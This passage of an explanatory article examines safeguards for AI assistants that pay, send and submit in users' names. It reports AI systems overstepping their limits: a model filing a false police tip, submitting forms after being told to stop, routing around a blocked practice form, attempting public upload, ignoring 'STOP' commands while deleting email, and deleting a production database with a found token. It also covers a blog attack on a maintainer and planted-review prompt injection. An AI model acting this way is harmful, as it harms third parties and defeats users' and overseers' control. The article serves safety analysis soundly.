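- The **credential provider**, such as a digital wallet, holds the user's payment details and releases them only for a valid mandate.
- The **merchant** sells the goods and signs the basket, including the price.
- The **merchant payment processor** handles the payment for the merchant.
- The **trusted surface** is the screen where the user reads a mandate and agrees to it.

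One company can play several or all of these roles. If a vendor supplies the assistant, the wallet and the consent screen, much of the proof consists of the vendor's claims about its own product.

The trusted surface must not use a language model. AP2 assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so it treats every model as a potential attacker. If a model produced the consent screen, planted text might make it show a limit of $120 while the user signed for $1,200. Fixed code instead displays what the mandate contains. The later checks must also run in fixed code, even if a shop uses a model to talk to assistants. Like parameter constraints, these checks still work when an attacker manipulates a model.

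But the assistant still drafts the mandate, and AP2 doesn't specify how the assistant should work out what the user wants. If the assistant misunderstands the request, the consent screen will show the mistaken mandate, and the user has to notice the error. One screen for a whole shopping task should at least cause less approval fatigue than a prompt at every step.

### Open and closed mandates

AP2 uses two kinds of mandate. The checkout mandate covers what the assistant may buy, and goes to the merchant. The payment mandate covers the amount, the payee and the card or account, and goes to the credential provider, the payment processor and sometimes the card network. Because the mandates are separate, the wallet doesn't need information about which shoes the user is buying.

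Each mandate can be open or closed. An open mandate sets conditions before a basket exists, while a closed one approves a particular basket or payment. A user who is present can look at the finished basket and sign the closed mandates directly. A user who will be away signs the open mandates, and the assistant later signs closed ones, which should meet the conditions the user set. AP2's first version had an "intent mandate" and a "cart mandate" for these purposes, but the current version uses neither.

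| Record | Who signs it | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Basket with prices | Merchant | Merchant, against the checkout mandate |
| Open checkout mandate | User, through the trusted surface | Merchant |
| Open payment mandate | User, through the trusted surface | Credential provider, processor and sometimes the network |
| Closed checkout mandate | User if present, otherwise the assistant | Merchant |
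| Closed payment mandate | User if present, otherwise the assistant | Credential provider, processor and sometimes the network |

The signatures are digital, so only the holder of a secret key can produce one, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. An open mandate names the assistant's public key, so a stolen mandate is useless to anyone who lacks the assistant's secret key. Both closed mandates contain a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the merchant's signed basket. If someone tries to use the payment for a different basket, the hashes won't match.

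AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes two meanings of the "user's signature". In one model, the user signs with a digital credential from an outside issuer that the shop trusts. In the other, the assistant's vendor signs with its own key after the user agrees on the vendor's consent screen. The second is simpler, but it proves only that the vendor reported the user's agreement. This might satisfy a shop, but it would be weak evidence in a dispute between the user and the vendor.

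AP2 also notes that an ordinary checkout page can often replace the whole procedure when the user is present, so mandates are most useful when the user is away.

### The $127 running shoes

Suppose a user wants a particular model of running shoe in a women's size 9 and will pay up to $120 in total within a week. With AP2, the purchase might go like this:

1. On Monday the assistant drafts an open checkout mandate. It lists the product code for that shoe and size, a quantity of one and two permitted shops. The open payment mandate sets a maximum of 12,000 cents, names the same shops and refers to the checkout mandate. Both expire in seven days.
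2. The trusted surface displays the conditions. The user confirms with a fingerprint, and the surface signs both mandates.
3. On Wednesday one of the shops has the shoes for $118 plus $9 shipping. It signs a basket with a total of $127.
4. The assistant signs the closed mandates and sends the payment mandates to the credential provider.
5. The credential provider compares the payment of 12,700 cents with the maximum of 12,000 and refuses. It sends back a signed receipt with an error and doesn't release the payment details.

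The merchant's check would not have caught this, because AP2's built-in conditions for the checkout mandate cover product codes, quantities and shops, but not prices. The refusal comes from the payment side, which checks only the final amount. A carefully built assistant product could also make the same comparison before signing and stop the request itself.

After the refusal, the assistant can keep looking until the week ends. If the shop cuts the price to $109 on Friday, the total is $118 and the payment can go through.

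The user in this example said "in total", which happens to match how AP2 applies its limit to the whole payment. AP2's documentation uses the example "buy these shoes for me when the price drops below $100". With a $100 limit, AP2 would refuse a $98 pair with $9 shipping, even though the price had dropped as the user asked. The assistant would have to ask or guess whether the user meant the $100 to include shipping.

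The documentation is also inconsistent about units. It defines the maximum for a single payment in cents, but one example gives the maximum as 100.50, which looks like dollars, and another uses 20000 for a $200 limit. A developer who wanted a $120 limit and copied the first format might write 120.00, which a wallet expecting cents would read as $1.20. That error would only block purchases. A wallet that read 12,000 cents as $12,000 would leave the user without a useful limit.

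Product codes are another practical difficulty because AP2 has no built-in condition for "any good running shoe in size 9", so the assistant has to choose the acceptable products before the user signs. If a shop can't tell whether a product meets the user's conditions, it can ask for the user to return and approve the basket. Developers can add new kinds of condition, but a shop that doesn't recognise one must treat that condition as failed.

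### An unwanted purchase that passes

Suppose one permitted shop charges $112 for the shoes plus $7 shipping and accepts no returns, while the other charges $85 including shipping and accepts returns for 30 days. A planted product review claims that the cheaper shop sends counterfeits. The assistant believes it and orders from the first shop for $119.

The order passes every check because the product code, quantity, shop, total, date and signatures are all correct. But the user has paid $34 more than necessary for shoes they can't return. The basket in AP2's documentation includes a return policy, but none of the built-in conditions can require one.

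AP2 calls this threat "manipulated discovery" and says the mandate limits the damage. That is true here, since the user can't lose more than $120. But the protection depends on the conditions the user signed. If planted text had led the assistant to include a fraudulent shop in Monday's draft, the user might have approved an unfamiliar name next to the right shoes. That shop could then sign a valid basket and send nothing, because the merchant's signature proves who made the offer, not that the merchant is honest.

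AP2 also gives only limited protection against duplicate orders. An assistant product must not reuse an open mandate until it has a signed rejection of the previous attempt. Credential providers and networks may refuse overlapping requests, but AP2 doesn't require them to. A faulty product could therefore order one pair from each shop if none of them kept track of its requests.

In a dispute over the $119 shoes, the mandates would probably help the shop, since they show that the user allowed that product, shop and amount. AP2 says a card network could compare the signed mandate with the customer's complaint, but leaves the procedure and liability rules to others. Good evidence of permission makes it easier to prove that an assistant exceeded its instructions, but harder to dispute a poor choice it made within them.

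There is little evidence yet of how AP2 works in real shops. Its developer samples use mock payment providers, and according to its documentation, mandates are expected to become important "in the near future".

### Payment tokens, card networks and virtual cards

Other designs prove less but are easier to use. One is the Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI and the payment company Stripe published in September 2025. After the user confirms a purchase in the assistant product, the product requests a payment token for one merchant and one checkout, with a maximum amount and an expiry time. The merchant can charge the token but never receives the card number. If the user had approved a $118 basket, a charge of $127 would fail.

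The token proves that the assistant product obtained permission for a payment of that size to that shop. It doesn't contain a signed description of what the user wanted, so the shop and the bank have to trust the product's account of the confirmation. OpenAI first used the protocol in ChatGPT, for American users' purchases from Etsy sellers.

Mastercard's scheme is closer to AP2. Its Agent Pay combines a stand-in for the card number with a record called Verifiable Intent, which shows merchants and others what the consumer authorised. In November 2026, Mastercard and Ant International, a payments company based in Singapore, announced that an assistant had used this method in a live purchase of a cup of coffee, following instructions the consumer had given in advance, according to The Paypers' *Mastercard, Antom test AI agent payments*. The purchase shows that the parts can work together, but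 it doesn't test what happens when the assistant buys the wrong thing.

Mastercard also has a version for businesses, Agent Pay for Machines. A company sets what its assistants may buy and how much they may spend, and Mastercard's system enforces those limits when a payment is made. Mastercard and Ant tested it in Singapore with an assistant that bought digital services. Companies already give employees purchasing cards with similar limits, so this may be easier to adopt than a new kind of consumer consent.

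Visa has concentrated more on identifying the assistant. Under its Trusted Agent Protocol, published in October 2025, an assistant signs its requests to a shop's website, so the shop can distinguish it from an unknown bot and decide whether to let it in. The signature doesn't show that the user wanted a particular item or size. Visa's wider programme, Intelligent Commerce, replaces card numbers with tokens and lets users set spending limits.

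These schemes may eventually converge. A FIDO working group is drawing on AP2 and Verifiable Intent for its own specifications, according to PYMNTS's *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance*. The Paypers' *Ant International expands AMP, partners with Visa* reports that Visa, Mastercard and Ant have also started work on a common way to identify assistants, although each network will keep its own checks. Ant's own protocol offers merchants, but not shoppers, a money-back guarantee for risks specific to assistants.

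The simplest option is a virtual card, an extra card number with its own spending cap. Some providers also let the user restrict the card to one shop or one payment. The card works at most online shops that take cards, without any changes by the shop. If the cap were $120, the issuer would decline the $127 order, as AP2's credential provider would. But the cap wouldn't block a $120 gift voucher bought instead of running shoes, and the card leaves no record of what the user asked for.

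| Design | What it proves or limits | Use so far |
|---|---|---|
| AP2 | Signed conditions on the product, shop, total and date | Developer samples with mock payments |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | Maximum amount for one merchant and checkout | ChatGPT, starting with American Etsy sellers |
| Mastercard Agent Pay with Verifiable Intent | What the consumer authorised | Live purchases, including the coffee |
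| Mastercard Agent Pay for Machines | A company's permitted purchases and spending limits | Pilot in Singapore |
| Visa Trusted Agent Protocol | Which assistant is contacting the shop | Offered to shops and developers |
| Virtual card | Maximum amount, sometimes one shop | Most online shops that take cards |

For someone who mainly fears overspending, a virtual card offers most of the protection of the newer schemes and is available now. The newer schemes are more useful when the user, the shop and the bank disagree about what the user asked for.

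### Disputing a mistaken card purchase

American credit card customers have some rights that don't depend on a mandate. The main rule is Regulation Z, which covers credit cards much as Regulation E covers electronic transfers from bank accounts.

Regulation Z limits a customer's liability for unauthorised use to $50. Use counts as unauthorised only if the person using the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder got no benefit from it. A customer who saves a card in an assistant product and asks the assistant to shop has given it at least apparent authority. Kiplinger, a personal finance publication, compares this to lending someone a credit card, where the bank treats the purchase as authorised even if that person buys the wrong thing. The comparison fits the wording of the regulation, although it comes from an article based on an interview with the head of an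 identity-checking company, not from a court ruling.

Customers can also dispute billing errors, which include charges for goods that never arrive or aren't what the seller agreed to supply. The customer has to write to the card issuer within 60 days of the first statement that shows the charge, and can withhold the disputed amount during the investigation. The issuer must resolve the dispute within two billing cycles or 90 days, whichever is shorter.

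This right depends on the agreement with the shop, so it matters who made the mistake:

| What happens | Likely result under Regulation Z |
|---|---|
| The assistant orders size 9 and the shop sends size 8 | The customer can dispute a billing error |
| The assistant orders size 8 by mistake and the shop sends size 8 | No billing error; the customer depends on the shop's return policy |
| The shop takes the money and sends nothing | The customer can dispute a billing error |
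| The assistant pays $127 despite a $120 limit | Unclear, but apparent authority favours the bank |
| A thief steals the card number from the assistant's vendor | The customer owes at most $50 |

A signed limit could help the customer most in the case shown in the fourth row. If the user only typed "don't spend more than $120" into a chat, the bank and the shop never saw the limit, and the assistant appeared to have permission. An open payment mandate would show them that it didn't have permission. A wallet that checked the mandate properly would have refused the payment, so the customer would mainly need this evidence if the wallet or network failed.

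According to Kiplinger, American Express is the only credit card provider that protects customers against incorrect purchases by assistants. The article doesn't give the conditions. A card issuer could limit the protection to assistants it has registered, or to cases where it holds a record of the customer's instructions. It might then not cover a mistake by an assistant that typed the card number into a shop's website. Customers should check their own card's terms before relying on the protection.

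Kiplinger also recommends using a separate account with a limited balance, turning on purchase alerts and complaining promptly in writing if something goes wrong. If the order was for the wrong size, though, returning the shoes will usually be faster than disputing the charge.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

A mandate proves the user's permission, but a shop may still refuse to deal with the assistant. Amazon has been in court over this since November 2025, when it sued the AI company Perplexity. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop in a customer's Amazon account.

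Comet runs on the user's computer. Its assistant sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions. Amazon had told Perplexity before and after the launch that it didn't allow this. Amazon's central complaint was that Comet didn't identify its assistant in the user-agent string, a label that browsers send to websites. That identification would have let Amazon block the assistant. Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law.

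In March 2026 a district judge ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant off Amazon while the case continued. She found strong evidence that Perplexity had entered customers' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's. The order never took full effect, because the appeals court put it on hold and then cancelled it on 4 August.

The appeals court's decision in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (Smith, 2026) depended on who had "accessed" Amazon's computers. Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly, since the pages went to the user's browser first. The court concluded that the user had accessed Amazon with the assistant's help, and that under the statute the assistant is a tool, not a person. Amazon had argued that Perplexity's servers were directing an autonomous shopper, very different from a browser that fills in an address.

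The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools* calls this the first federal appeals ruling on whether assistants acting for users can legally access online platforms. But the court decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win its anti-hacking claims on the facts so far, and it didn't consider who pays for a mistaken order. Its reasoning could work against shoppers, because it supports an argument banks might make, that an assistant is only the customer's tool.

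Amazon asked the full appeals court to reconsider, calling the assistant "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court refused on 10 September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported.

On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relied more on contract law and accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). Amazon had begun blocking Meta's assistant, Muse, the evening before. Shoppers who used Muse saw a message that its access broke Amazon's Conditions of Use, to which customers had agreed. A contract argument may therefore involve customers more directly than the anti-hacking claims did.

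Amazon says that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says that Muse can use details from secure storage without seeing passwords or payment methods. Like the banks, Amazon has a commercial interest. It has its own shopping assistants, and Perplexity argues that Amazon wants to keep assistants out because they don't look at its advertising.

At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about the conduct of Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). By 1 December, the judge had dismissed part of the amended suit but allowed the claims about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). The August ruling depended on how Comet exchanged data with Amazon, so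 a phone version that works differently might lead to a different result.

AP2 wouldn't settle this dispute even if both companies adopted it, because it lets merchants refuse assistants they don't trust. Amazon could receive a valid mandate for a pair of shoes and still turn the assistant away.

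## Publishing, sending and submitting in the user's name

A shop such as Amazon can turn an assistant away, but someone who receives an email usually can't tell that an assistant wrote it. The same is true of people who read a social post or web page, download public code or process a web form. All of this material is sent or published in the user's name and reaches people who never agreed to deal with an assistant.

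Suppose a plumber did a poor job and the user asks the assistant to complain. The assistant could email the same text to the plumber, post it on a review site, or submit it to a consumer protection office through an online form. The email starts an argument that the user and the plumber can settle between themselves. The review may drive away customers, and if the assistant got a fact wrong, the user may have defamed the plumber. The form may start an official inquiry. But the assistant product may handle all three in much the same way, as a tool call with some text and a destination.

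### Controls on outgoing words

The table runs roughly from the strongest control to the weakest, except for the last row, which can strengthen any of the others.

| Control | What happens before anyone receives the words | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Draft only | A person opens the draft and sends or publishes it | Errors the person doesn't notice |
| Approval before sending | The product shows the action and waits for the user | The same errors, and more of them as prompts multiply |
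| Limits on recipients or audience | Software refuses any destination outside a list | Anything sent to a permitted destination |
| Delayed sending | The message waits for a set time, and the user can cancel it | Everything, if nobody looks |
| A second person publishes | Someone other than the user decides | Errors that neither person notices |

A draft-only assistant has no tool for sending, so neither a planted instruction nor a misunderstanding can make it send a message. An assistant with an approval prompt does have the tool, and one click from the user sends the message. The user has to open a draft to send it, which at least puts the full text on the screen, whereas an approval prompt may show only a summary. But a draft-only assistant can't answer anyone while the user is asleep.

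Limits on recipients are a form of parameter constraint. Whether they are weaker than approval depends on how much mail there is. Someone who approves three messages a day probably reads them, but a fixed list may protect better at a hundred a day, when the reviewer may get tired. A list of addresses doesn't always limit the audience, because one address can belong to a mailing list with thousands of subscribers and a public archive.

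Delays help least. Gmail's "Undo Send" holds a message for at most 30 seconds, which lets users stop a mistake they notice immediately but doesn't help if they are away. An hour's delay with a notification would catch more mistakes, but it would also hold up urgent replies.

### Claude's move from drafting to sending

Until August 2026, Claude's Gmail connector could write drafts but not send them, which 9to5Google's *Claude can now send emails in Gmail, even without your approval* calls a notable omission. Anthropic then added sending, replying and forwarding. According to TechRadar, the company wrote, "You control when it needs your approval," and many users replied that they didn't want emails sent before they had seen them.

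The headline about sending without approval overstated the change at the time. *Claude can now send Gmail replies, while Cowork expands to paid plans*, a post by Kylon, which sells a rival product, reports that by default Claude still asked before sending each message. An apparent earlier version of Anthropic's help page describes the same default, with no exception for auto mode.

The current version, Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors*, says Claude asks by default "outside Auto mode". In auto mode it can send, reply and forward without asking, unless an automated check flags the message or the organisation requires approval. The headline is a fairer description now than it was in August, because Anthropic began making auto mode the default in most Claude apps in late October.

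An organisation can again limit Claude to drafting mail by changing Claude's settings. Gmail's scopes can't set this limit, because none covers drafts alone. Anthropic's *Gmail* page lists "create_draft" as a separate tool from "send_message", "reply" and "forward", so an owner can block the last three and still let Claude write drafts. If the owner blocks only "send_message", Claude can still send mail with the other two. Leaving "forward" unblocked is probably the worst oversight, because Claude could then pass on a long message that someone else wrote in confidence.

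Claude can also reach outsiders through its other Google connectors. It can share a Drive file or add people to a calendar event, which may send them an invitation containing the event's text. It can also edit a Google Doc live, with no draft stage, so a client who has the document open can read each sentence as Claude adds it. To limit Claude to drafting when a document is shared, the user can have it work on a private copy.

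### Staged publication

Websites have long separated writing from publishing. WordPress.com, which hosts websites and lets assistants connect to them, gives each account on a site a role. A contributor can write posts and submit them for review, while an editor can publish them. An assistant that works through a contributor's account has the same limit, so an editor has to publish its posts. The website enforces this limit, so nothing that happens inside the assistant product can remove it.

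The protection disappears if the assistant uses the site owner's account, which can publish anything. Many small sites have only that account. Their owners could create a contributor account for the assistant and publish its posts from their own, although no second person would then be involved.

Kylon applies the idea to email. When an assistant in its product writes a message, the draft appears in a team channel with the recipient, subject and full text, where a colleague can correct and approve it even if the mailbox isn't theirs. A colleague who knows the client may spot a wrong address that the user would miss, but everyone in the channel can also read any private facts in the draft. Kylon gives no figures on how often colleagues catch errors. It advises companies to start with a narrow mailbox and a defined group of recipients, and to count corrections, duplicate messages and attempts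 to write to the wrong person before loosening any restrictions, which seems sensible for any product.

Adobe reviews Claude's work at the end of a longer process. Its merchandising team keeps pricing and promotional pages up to date for more than 90 countries in more than 30 languages. According to Anthropic, Claude builds and checks those pages in auto mode, then engineers receive the finished changes as pull requests, which they can inspect before accepting. Claude can therefore work for hours without interruption, and people can still check the changes before customers see them. But reviewers may miss some errors, because an engineer who can see that a price has changed on a Thai page may not be able to read the sentence next to it.

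### The false homicide tip

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic was running an automated test in which the model made up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then performed them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). One of those pages was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the police collect tips from the public, so sending a tip was an obvious example task.

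In the text, which Geo News (2026) reproduces, the model wrote that it might have information about the case and recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near a street that the page named. The page described no suspect, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). The model also asked the police to get in touch if the information was relevant, but left the name and contact fields blank, as the Greek news site Reporter.gr notes.

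Anthropic, quoted in PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026), said that Claude appeared to be producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone to achieve a goal. This is plausible, since the task gave the model no reason to deceive the police. But the police received the text without the instructions that made it an example.

A spam filter caught the tip, and it never reached the unit that vets tips for investigators. Police also said there was no sign of unauthorised access to their systems, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. Anthropic found the submission on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and stopped the test. It told the police on 7 October, and they had not known about the submission until then. The department called the delay in detecting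 and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*.

It was lucky that the filter, the last safeguard, caught this message. Nobody has explained why it did, and a tip with a name and a phone number might have got through. Anthropic found most of the cases in its October report because it keeps transcripts of its tests and had begun reviewing them in July. A person whose assistant submits a strange form at home would have to read through the assistant's past work to find out, or wait for someone to call.

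It is also unclear who would be legally responsible. Knowingly giving the police a false report is a misdemeanour in Pennsylvania, but Geo News points out that the law refers to "a person". The model isn't a person, and apparently nobody at Anthropic knew about the tip when the model sent it.

### Forbidden acts and allowed acts

Anthropic had told the model never to log in to an account, create one, enter personal data, make a purchase or submit anything that could have destructive consequences. The instructions did not rule out submitting forms.

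Every item on that list blocks a harm someone had foreseen. Submitting a tip form requires no account or payment and deletes nothing, so a literal reader could conclude that the list permitted it. A false murder tip might still count as "destructive" if it sent detectives after an innocent person, but the model had to judge that for itself.

A list of allowed acts, by contrast, blocks everything not on it. For this test it might have covered opening pages, scrolling, following links and typing into fields. Software enforcing the list would have blocked the submission of the tip, even though nobody had thought of murder tips. It would also have blocked many harmless acts, such as submitting a search, because a search box is often a form too.

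If someone forgets an item on a list of forbidden acts, the assistant may do something harmful that nobody notices for ten weeks. Forgetting an item on a list of allowed acts stops the assistant from finishing a task, so the user notices the same day and asks for the missing permission. A list of forbidden acts may be good enough for reading and searching, but a list of allowed acts seems worth the annoyance for anything that goes out in a person's name.

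But a list offers little protection if it exists only as an instruction. Southern reports that in another of Anthropic's cases, a model submitted a form on a government website even though the company had explicitly told it to stop before the last step. In a further case, a practice copy of a government form didn't work, so the model found the real website and submitted the form there. A browser rule that blocked submissions to any site outside the test would have prevented the second submission, however the model interpreted its instructions.

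The US State Department has separately confirmed that an Anthropic model filed 20 applications for nonimmigrant visas, such as those for visitors and students. The applications were incomplete, and the department processed none. PJ Media dates 19 of them to August 2025 and one to May 2026, but HuffPost's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* places them all in 2026. Anthropic did not name the agencies in its report, so it is unclear whether the practice form is one of the 20.

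Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the break-ins during its cybersecurity tests. A White House task force used harsher words, "unauthorised and fraudulent use of government and other systems". Anthropic is right about the damage, though the recipients helped limit it, since the police website's filter stopped the tip.

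Anthropic has cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably detects this behaviour. Its customers can't do the same, because an assistant that sends mail and fills in forms needs access to the real services.

### One report, two destinations

Anthropic attributes most of the cases to "persistence", its term for Claude working around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task as given. The homicide tip doesn't fit this description very well, since nothing had blocked the model, but the practice form and an incident from Anthropic's own offices do.

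After failing to upload a report to an internal drive, Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode's check blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do next, according to Anthropic. The company offers this as an example of the check working and doesn't say how often such attempts occur.

After the upload failed, the assistant switched from a drive that colleagues could open to a site that anyone could read, though the report was just as sensitive as before. Permission to "upload the report", without a named destination, would have covered both. The permission should therefore name the destination, and if the upload there fails, the assistant should ask the user before trying another.

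Before Claude sends code to a repository or opens a pull request, auto mode now checks whether the repository is public, private or trusted. Anthropic also lists sending a user's code or secrets somewhere external among the actions the check should never approve. A user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand.

This kind of check suits code repositories because the hosting service records who can see them. Email addresses and web forms have no such record. Software can't detect from a tip form's layout that a homicide unit may receive the submission, although a person would know from the page around it. For email addresses and forms, a list of destinations the user has approved is safer than a guess about each new one. Even a repository's recorded visibility can go out of date, because the owner may later make the repository public, along with its older files.

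Taking something down quickly is not much of a substitute. In one of the cybersecurity tests, a Claude model published a software package to a public registry, from which programmers' computers download code. Fortune (2026) reports that 15 systems installed the package in the roughly one hour it was available.

### The attack on a software maintainer

In February 2026 an assistant published a blog post personally attacking Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain Matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. The assistant, which ran on OpenClaw and went by the name MJ Rathbun, had proposed a change to Matplotlib's code. Shambaugh closed the proposal because the project wanted a human behind each contribution. The assistant then looked into his past work and, in the post, accused him of prejudice and gatekeeping. It later posted an apology.

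The person who had set it up later came forward anonymously. They said the assistant had its own accounts and ran on an isolated machine, and that its job was to find and fix bugs in scientific software, though it could also publish a blog. A file describing its personality contained instructions to have strong opinions and not back down. The operator denied ordering the attack and said they had not read the post before it appeared.

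The operator's anonymous denial is weak evidence, and they may have had a larger part in the post. But an assistant with a combative personality, permission to publish on a blog and nobody reading its drafts could have produced the post without further orders.

The operator ran the assistant on an isolated machine with separate accounts. These precautions kept it away from the operator's own files, as most advice on least privilege recommends, but did not protect Shambaugh. They also meant that the post appeared under an invented name, and because the operator came forward only anonymously, Shambaugh still had no named person to hold responsible.

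A maintainer had to accept the assistant's code before it could enter Matplotlib, but nobody had to approve the blog post. Draft-only access to the blog would have taken a few minutes a week of the operator's time, without limiting how much code the assistant could propose.

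## Mistakes without an attacker, and what can be undone

The false murder tip had no attacker behind it. Anthropic gives four reasons why an assistant might take a dangerous action, and only one of them requires an outsider:

1. **Overreach.** The assistant understands the user's goal but does more than the user would approve, such as deleting something that seemed to be in the way.
2. **Honest mistake.** The assistant is wrong about what an action will affect. For example, it treats a shared resource as a test copy.
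3. **Prompt injection.** Planted text redirects it.
4. **A misaligned model.** The model pursues a goal of its own. In March 2026 Anthropic said it did not see this in practice, though it tests every model for it.

Misreading a fact and going beyond the user's request need different safeguards. If the assistant reads the plumber's £240 bill as £2,400, that is an honest mistake, and rechecking the invoice would correct it. If it pays the right amount but also settles an electricity bill it found in the mailbox, it has the facts right but has done something the user didn't ask for. Checking the facts again wouldn't prevent that, so the assistant has to ask before paying the second bill, or software has to block the payment.

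### "Clean up old branches" and "cancel my job"

In one example that Anthropic adapted from its internal incident log, a user asked Claude to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work in a code project, and it can exist on the programmer's computer, on a server shared with colleagues, or both. Claude listed the branches on the server, selected those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their computer.

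In the second, a user said "cancel my job", meaning a program running on a group of shared computers. Claude looked through the running jobs, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it. That job could have belonged to someone else.

In both cases the request left out a detail and the assistant supplied it. The second omission is easier to fix, because "my" limits the request to the user's own jobs, and looking up the owner takes one read action. The assistant can't look up which branches the first user had in mind, so it has to show the list and ask.

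### The inbox of a Meta safety researcher

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, ran the OpenClaw assistant on a Mac mini, where it could execute commands, including ones that searched her Gmail and moved messages to the trash. In February 2026, she added her personal inbox while the assistant was archiving old mail in other accounts, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*. She told it to "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you to", according to her post, which Willison (2026) reproduces.

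The same workflow had worked well on a small test inbox for weeks. The real inbox was so large that OpenClaw had to summarise the conversation to save space, and Yue said the summary lost her instruction. It seems to have kept the archiving job but dropped the restriction on this one inbox. She wasn't sure this was the whole cause. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying she had earlier deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find, and might have missed something.

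Her screenshots show a command to trash every message older than 15 February except those on a list to keep. Between 6:01 and 6:03 p.m. she typed "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW". The assistant carried on until she ran to the computer and ended its processes.

She lacked a rule outside the conversation. Suggesting what to delete only requires read access, so a token with Gmail's read-only scope would have been enough for this inbox. Gmail would then have blocked the deletions regardless of what the summary left out.

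Press accounts differ on how much email Yue lost. Goldman (2026) wrote in Fortune that the assistant deleted her "entire inbox". The Blaze repeated this and added that she had told the assistant to manage the inbox, when she had asked only for suggestions. Both overstate the loss, because the command in the screenshot spared recent mail and the keep list, and Yue interrupted the work. The assistant later reported trashing or archiving hundreds of emails, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* understates the loss by recording only an attempt to delete mail.

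Archiving only removes a message from the inbox, and Gmail normally keeps trashed mail for 30 days, so Yue could probably have restored nearly everything. She didn't say in her posts about the incident whether she did.

### The PocketOS database

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use for reservations, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026, an AI assistant deleted the company's live database. The assistant worked in Cursor, a program for writing code, and ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the deletion the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Railway, which hosted the data, gave its account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Mahmoud Abdelwahab.

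The assistant was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy where developers try out changes. It found a credential mismatch and set out to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage on Railway. It searched for a token and found one in an unrelated file. (Anthropic's March examples include an assistant that similarly began searching settings files for other tokens after a login error.) Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it gave access to the whole account. The assistant deleted the volume with a single call that took nine seconds.

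Crane complained that Railway's tokens could not be narrowed. Abdelwahab says narrower ones existed, but concedes that Railway's setup process didn't make clear which to choose. They may both be right, because the narrower tokens limit where a token works, down to a single environment, whereas Crane needed one limited to changing domains. Of the options Abdelwahab lists, only OAuth, which Railway designed for outside apps, seems to limit what a token can do in that way.

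This was both overreach and an honest mistake. Nobody had asked the assistant to delete anything or to use that token. When Crane questioned it, the assistant wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Crane calls this explanation a confession. Commenters on the programmers' forum Hacker News objected that a model asked to explain itself will write something plausible whether or not it is true, so the text is weak evidence of what led to the deletion.

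The explanation does quote one of the assistant's standing rules, which forbade destructive commands in git, the tool that tracks changes to code, unless the user asked for them. Deleting a storage volume is not a git command, so once again the list of forbidden acts did not include what the assistant did.

Railway's API also lacked a check. It deleted the volume immediately, whereas a person who deleted the same volume through Railway's dashboard would have had 48 hours to change their mind.

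At first the loss looked permanent. The backups PocketOS relied on were in the same volume and were deleted with it, and the newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, rental firms couldn't find the bookings of customers at the counter. Crane spent the day helping them rebuild records from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. On 27 April he announced that Railway had recovered the data (Tom's Hardware, *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*, 2026), and Abdelwahab says the customer got all of it back.

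Several accounts leave out the recovery or get the facts wrong. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) still records "significant data loss". The Freedom of the Press Foundation says the assistant deleted the company's production code after the developer gave it access to the production environment. The assistant actually deleted data, using a token whose reach Crane says he didn't know. Crane's own post predates the recovery, so anyone who reads only that post won't learn how the incident ended.

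### Trash, version history and backups

A trash folder or delayed deletion lets people undo an assistant's mistaken deletion without working out why the assistant made it. Version history lets them do the same when the assistant has overwritten a document.

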